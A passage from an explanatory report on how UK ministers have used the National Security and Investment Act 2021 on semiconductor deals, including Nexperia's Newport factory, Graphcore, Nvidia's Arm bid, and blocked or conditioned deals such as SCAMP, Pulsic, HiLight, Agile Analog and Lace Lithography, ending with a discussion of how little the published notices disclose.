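Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, raised its stake in the factory from 14% to 100% in July 2021. Because ministers already knew about the deal when the Act came into force, they had until early July 2022 to call it in. Kwasi Kwarteng, then Business Secretary, did so in May 2022.

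In November 2022 Grant Shapps, by then Business Secretary, ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86% of the business. He gave two reasons. The first was that Nexperia might restart work at the factory on compound semiconductors, which combine two or more elements and are used in radar and communications, and the resulting know-how could undermine UK capabilities. The second was that the factory sits in a cluster of compound semiconductor companies in South Wales. Nexperia might gain access to those companies' expertise, and the companies' links with the site might keep them out of future national security projects. Neither reason concerned the power chips that the factory was making at the time.

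Nexperia said that the decision was wrong and put more than 500 jobs at risk. It also complained that ministers had ignored its offers to stay out of the compound semiconductor work that worried them and to give the government a direct role in managing the site. The offer to stay out of compound semiconductors addressed the first concern, if the government could enforce it. It did less to address the second, because limiting what the factory makes does not stop its staff from learning from the neighbours. No court ruled on the dispute.

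Nexperia agreed in November 2023 to sell the factory to the American chipmaker Vishay for $177 million, and the sale closed in March 2024. Vishay bought it through a subsidiary, Siliconix. Ministers also issued a final order on this purchase, allowing it subject to conditions.

Judging from the schedules, Siliconix probably had to notify, because the Act was in force by then and the advanced materials schedule covers "chip and device fabrication". The computing hardware schedule probably did not apply, since a power switch is not a processing unit. The reasons for the 2022 order also point towards advanced materials.

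### SoftBank and Graphcore

Graphcore is the closest of these cases to the centre of the computing hardware sector. The Bristol company designs chips for training and running AI models, which it calls intelligence processing units. Each chip has well over a thousand small cores with their own memory beside them, which reduces the time spent fetching data from elsewhere. Graphcore influenced chip design more than it influenced the market. Investors valued it at about $2.8 billion in 2020, but its revenue in 2022 was only $2.7 million.

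SoftBank, the Japanese investment group that also controls Arm, announced in July 2024 that it had acquired the whole company. It did not disclose the price, which press reports put at around $600 million.

Mandatory notification almost certainly applied, because SoftBank was buying all the shares in a UK designer of AI processors. This is an inference from the law, and no known official document confirms that SoftBank notified the government, that ministers called the deal in or that they cleared it.

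Ministers do not have to publish anything about a deal they clear, even after a full assessment, so the lack of a public decision on SoftBank's purchase of Graphcore is normal. They must publish a notice when they make a final order, which the UK government lists in *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021*, but no final order over Graphcore is known. Most likely, SoftBank notified the government and ministers cleared the deal without conditions, since completing it without approval would have made the purchase void. It is not publicly known whether they cleared it in the first 30 working days or after a call-in.

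The same gap makes it harder to judge how ministers treat AI chips. They may clear a deal without conditions after months of questions about where designs will go and who will use them, and outsiders would learn of those questions only if one of the parties disclosed them.

### Nvidia's bid for Arm

Arm, based in Cambridge, designs processor cores and owns the instruction set that they run. It licenses both to other companies, which use them in their own chips. Most smartphones use its designs, as do many data-centre processors, including the central processors that Nvidia pairs with its AI chips. Arm therefore matters a great deal to AI compute, although the graphics processors that do most of the calculation are not based on its designs.

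In September 2020, Nvidia agreed to buy Arm from SoftBank for $40 billion. The NSI Act was not yet law, and companies did not have to notify UK authorities of mergers. Ministers used the *Enterprise Act 2002*, which let them intervene in a merger on certain public interest grounds, including national security. Dowden, then Digital Secretary, who would later call in FTDI, issued an intervention notice in April 2021.

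The notice required the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's merger regulator, to report on the deal. The CMA found that Nvidia could harm its rivals by restricting their access to Arm's technology. In November 2021 Nadine Dorries, Dowden's successor, ordered an in-depth inquiry into both competition and national security. The US Federal Trade Commission sued to block the deal the following month, and Nvidia and SoftBank abandoned it in February 2022. UK ministers never made a final decision, so the case does not show that they considered the purchase a security risk.

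A buyer of Arm today would have to notify under the computing hardware schedule. The NSI Act took national security out of the Enterprise Act's merger rules, so the Cabinet Office would assess the security risk while the CMA examined competition. The main objection regulators raised in public was that one chip company would control technology its competitors needed. That objection would not be enough for ministers to block the deal under the NSI Act unless they were satisfied that the deal also created a risk to national security.

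## Cases about chip designs, design software and university research

A buyer can acquire chip technology without taking over a factory, and sometimes without buying a company. Of the five such deals described here, ministers blocked three in 2022, all with Chinese buyers, and allowed two with conditions in 2025 and 2026. Two of the five were for university technology, which is an asset rather than a company, so the buyers had no duty to notify.

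### SCAMP and Beijing Infinite Vision

SCAMP is a family of vision chips from the University of Manchester. Each pixel has a small processor beside its light sensor. These processors work simultaneously, so the chip can find edges or follow a moving object before any image leaves the chip. It can then send out only the result, such as the object's position. An ordinary digital camera sends the whole image to a separate processor for analysis. Moving all that data takes time and power, even though a robot may need only the position of an obstacle.

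This design suits small machines that must react quickly while using little power. The university's commercial arm listed robotics, virtual reality and surveillance among its uses, according to DWF's *National security concerns lead to UK's first NSI Act acquisition block* (2022). The design cannot replace the processors that train large AI models in data centres.

Beijing Infinite Vision Technology agreed a licence to develop, make and sell products based on the SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7 technology. DWF found that the company's website described a business in 3D images, animation and virtual reality. The company apparently wanted the technology for children's toys, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Government blocks Chinese takeover of UK tech firm on national security grounds* (2022). Kwarteng blocked the licence on 20 July 2022, the first time ministers had blocked a deal under the Act.

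The UK government's *Publication of notice of final order* (2022) gives three linked reasons: the technology has both civilian and military uses, someone could use it to build "defence or technological capabilities" that may threaten the UK, and the risk would arise once the intellectual property passed to the buyer. Both law firms mention drones and missiles, and a briefing by a third firm, HFW, *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, adds that the government thought the buyer had links to the Chinese state, but the notice includes neither point.

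The licence was an asset deal, and the university notified the government voluntarily. HFW correctly says that the technology belongs to one of the 17 sectors. The advanced materials schedule in the *National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities)* lists "imaging systems with on-chip (smart) processing". If the university had moved SCAMP into a company and sold 30% of the shares, the buyer would have had to notify the government.

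Ministers varied the order in January 2023. The UK government's *Publication of notice of final order variation* (2023) keeps the block, clarifies the university's obligations regarding its employees, and lets the university share the technology in certain circumstances if the minister agrees. The original order must therefore have bound the university in ways that the July notice, which described only the block on one licence, did not disclose.

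### Pulsic

Pulsic, a Bristol company founded in 2000, makes electronic design automation software. Its tools help engineers turn a chip's logic into a physical layout by arranging the main blocks on the silicon, placing the components and routing the wires between them. Chipmakers including TSMC and Intel have used its products, according to the Taipei Times (2022). Software of this kind is essential for designing AI chips, which have far too many components to lay out by hand.

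The buyer was Super Orange HK Holding, a Hong Kong company less than a year old. The Taipei Times traced its ownership through a Nanjing software company to UniVista, a Shanghai developer of chip-design software. UniVista's second-largest owner was China's state-backed chip fund, known as the "Big Fund". UniVista's co-chief executives had previously run the Chinese businesses of Synopsys and Cadence, the two American companies that dominate the market for chip-design software.

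Kwarteng blocked the purchase of all Pulsic's shares on 17 August 2022. Mishcon de Reya quotes one risk, that Pulsic's know-how could be used to help build "cutting-edge integrated circuits" for civilian or military supply chains. eeNews Europe's *UK blocks purchase of Pulsic on security grounds* describes another, that someone could use Pulsic's software to secretly insert features into customers' chips, including chips for defence. The first risk depends on what the buyer learns, and the second on what it could do to other companies' products while it owned the software.

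Pulsic made chip-design software in the UK, so notification was probably mandatory. Yet *Pulsic Takeover Bid by Chinese Firm Blocked* (Zou, 2022) reports that UniVista said it had made a voluntary filing in January 2022. UniVista may have used "voluntary" loosely, or its lawyers may have thought that a design tool fell outside the listed sectors. The planned Semiconductors schedule covers chip design more broadly, so it should leave less room for that argument.

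Cadence appears to have bought Pulsic later. SemiWiki, a trade blog, praised that acquisition and criticised British politicians for blocking the earlier sale. No known final order covers a sale to Cadence. If ministers cleared it without conditions, their objection in 2022 was to the buyer and not to foreign ownership in general.

### HiLight Research

HiLight Research designs chips for optical links. A chip at one end of a link drives a laser that turns electrical signals into light, and a chip at the other end amplifies the weak signal from a light detector so that a computer can read it. Data centres use optical links to carry data between racks of processors, so the general technology is relevant to AI compute, although ministers did not mention AI in this case.

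SiLight (Shanghai) Semiconductors proposed to buy all of HiLight Research, in which it held no shares. Ministers blocked the deal on 19 December 2022. The UK government's *Acquisition of HiLight Research limited by SiLight (Shanghai) Semiconductors Limited* (2022) gives one reason, that HiLight's technology could be used to build "technological capabilities" that may present national security risks. Unlike the SCAMP notice, it does not mention defence or dual-use applications.

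Because HiLight was an entity and the buyer's stake would have risen from zero to 100%, notification was mandatory if HiLight carried on a listed activity in the UK. The obvious candidate is "chip and device design" in the advanced materials schedule. The computing hardware schedule fits less well because a chip that drives a laser is not a processing unit.

### Agile Analog

Agile Analog licenses designs for analogue circuits, which chip designers can build into their own products. Analogue circuits handle continuously varying quantities such as voltage and temperature. Digital processors represent data as ones and zeros, but they still need analogue circuits to regulate their power, monitor their temperature and convert signals from outside.

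Delin Ventures wanted another 48.9% of Agile, which would raise its stake from below 75% to 75% or more, so it must already have held between 26.1% and 51.1%. Menon (2025), in *Delin’s control of UK’s Agile cleared with security conditions*, identifies Delin's founder as Igor Linshits, a Georgian-born entrepreneur who developed the Russian internet company mail.ru and property in Moscow.

Ministers allowed the purchase on 26 June 2025. The UK government's *Acquisition of an additional 48.9% shareholding in Agile Analog Limited* (2025) sets out two groups of conditions. The parties must meet requirements on the membership and decisions of Agile Analog's board, including security vetting for some directors. They must also tell the government before Agile Analog transfers assets or intellectual property to Delin.

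The second condition fills a gap in the Act, which does not normally require parties to report asset deals such as a transfer of designs from Agile Analog to its owner. The order does not forbid such a transfer, but it gives officials time to consider calling it in.

The risk cited also differed from those in the 2022 cases. It related to Agile Analog's "role as a supplier to the microelectronics industry", which suggests a concern about the company's customers as well as its designs. The UK government varied the order on 17 December 2025, changing only a deadline for meeting some of the requirements.

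Agile Analog was an entity, and Delin's stake crossed a threshold, so notification was probably mandatory. "Chip and device design" again seems the best fit. Clifford Chance's breakdown of that year's final orders supports this, since it links none of them to computing hardware. The government does not appear to have classified the company as computing hardware, although analogue circuits inside a processor are arguably intellectual property "relating to" processing units.

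### Atom-beam lithography from Birmingham

Chipmakers print the finest layers of today's leading AI chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Mirrors direct the light onto a mask that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, and more mirrors project a smaller image of that pattern onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Light spreads as it passes through an optical system, so its wavelength limits how small the printed features can be. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines, which cost more than $350 million each, according to The Next Web's *Lace raises $40M to replace chip-making light with helium atoms* (2026).

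Lace Lithography, a Norwegian company founded in 2023, wants to use a beam of helium atoms instead of light. Atoms also behave as waves, but their wavelength is far shorter, so they can in principle draw much finer features. eeNews Europe's *Lace Lithography uses atoms to go beyond EUVL* describes the method as direct patterning without a mask.

The Next Web reports that Lace's beam is about 0.1 nanometres wide, "135 times finer" than EUV light. That figure compares a beam's width with a wavelength, so it doesn't show how much finished chips would improve. The article's estimate that features could be up to ten times smaller is more useful, but it depends on whether the method works at manufacturing scale. Lace has prototypes and hopes to put a test tool in a pilot factory around 2029. *Lace snags €40M for beyond-EUV litho* (van Gerven, 2026) says the company plans commercial use in the next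 decade.

Lace sought to buy patent applications and related know-how from the University of Birmingham. A junior minister made a final order on the deal, according to the Cabinet Office's *Acquisition of patent applications and associated know-how for intellectual property* (2026), published on 5 August 2026. Menon (2026) confirms in *Norway’s Lace gains conditional UK approval to buy Birmingham University chip IP* that the order allowed the purchase with conditions.

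Patent applications and know-how are assets, so notification could not have been mandatory. It probably would have been for a purchase of shares in a UK company developing the same method, because the advanced materials schedule covers chip fabrication and the development of things designed for use in production. Lace's backers include Microsoft's venture fund and a Norwegian state investment company. Ministers still attached conditions, even though the technology is years from producing a commercial chip.

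### Buyers and outcomes

| Target | Buyer | Entity or asset | Mandatory notification? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAMP technology, University of Manchester | Beijing Infinite Vision | Asset | No | Blocked, July 2022 |
| Pulsic | Super Orange, owned by UniVista of Shanghai | Entity | Probably | Blocked, August 2022 |
| HiLight Research | SiLight (Shanghai) | Entity | Probably | Blocked, December 2022 |
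| Agile Analog | Delin Ventures | Entity | Probably | Allowed with conditions, June 2025 |
| Atom-beam lithography, University of Birmingham | Lace Lithography of Norway | Asset | No | Allowed with conditions, August 2026 |

The table shows no link between the duty to notify and the outcome. Ministers blocked one asset deal and allowed another, and did the same with companies.

The buyer's origin fits the pattern better, since ministers blocked all three Chinese buyers and neither of the others. But there are only five cases, and all the blocks date from 2022, so a change in policy could explain part of the difference. Chinese backing does not always lead to a block. In May 2026 ministers let Haylo Labs, a Chinese-backed investor, buy the British chipmaker Plessey Semiconductors, according to *Haylo Labs ordered by UK govt to protect IP with Plessey buyout* (Menon, 2026). The conditions covered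 information, personnel security and notification, and required Haylo to protect intellectual property in microLEDs, the tiny light sources used in some displays.

The type of risk may explain some of the remaining differences between the decisions. At Agile Analog, the concern was the company's dealings with its customers, which vetted directors can monitor. Conditions are less useful when the risk is that the buyer will acquire know-how, because the buyer can't unlearn it. That would explain the SCAMP decision, where the cited risk arose from the transfer itself. It does not explain why conditions were enough for Lace, which was also buying know-how, or for Haylo. Ministers most likely trusted those buyers more, or thought they could enforce conditions against them, but the public record does not establish either.

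### How much the notices disclose

The Act requires a published notice to summarise the order, its effect and the reasons for it. Ministers may leave out anything they think would harm national security or someone's commercial interests.

Critics have a good case that the result is of little use to later buyers. The sentence about HiLight's "technological capabilities" could apply to almost any chip designer. An investor considering a similar company cannot tell whether the problem was the chips, SiLight's owners or HiLight's customers, or whether safeguards would have saved the deal. The Taipei Times similarly complained that regulators had blocked the Pulsic deal "with little explanation". That seems harsh, since the reported reasons were more specific than those given for HiLight, but they still did not explain what was wrong with the buyer.

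WorldECR's *Sending a signal* (2022) argues that the government probably meant the SCAMP decision as a signal to people beyond the parties. If so, the signal was crude, because universities could learn from it that a licence to a Chinese company might be blocked, but not which licences would be safe.

The government says national security limits what it can disclose. Its 2021 statement on when it expects to call deals in was very general, but the government said it was as detailed as the subject allowed, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK National Security Act 2021* (2021). There are sound reasons for this caution. A full account of how someone could tamper with chips through Pulsic's software might help an attacker and frighten away Pulsic's customers. Details about a buyer could reveal what the intelligence agencies know, and a precise list of unacceptable features would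 help hostile buyers design deals that avoid them.

These arguments justify withholding evidence and methods. They are much weaker reasons for withholding the sector, whether anyone notified the deal, or whether ministers considered conditions before blocking it. The government already publishes sector totals for final orders, so naming the sector in each notice would rarely reveal much. Buyers would also learn whether ministers classify a company such as Agile Analog under computing hardware or advanced materials.

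Litigation is unlikely to produce fuller notices. In the FTDI case, the court found the order's reasons inadequate but still upheld the order. Paul, Weiss' *UK Court Confirms High Bar to Challenging Government’s FDI Decisions* says the ruling confirms how hard such decisions are to overturn.
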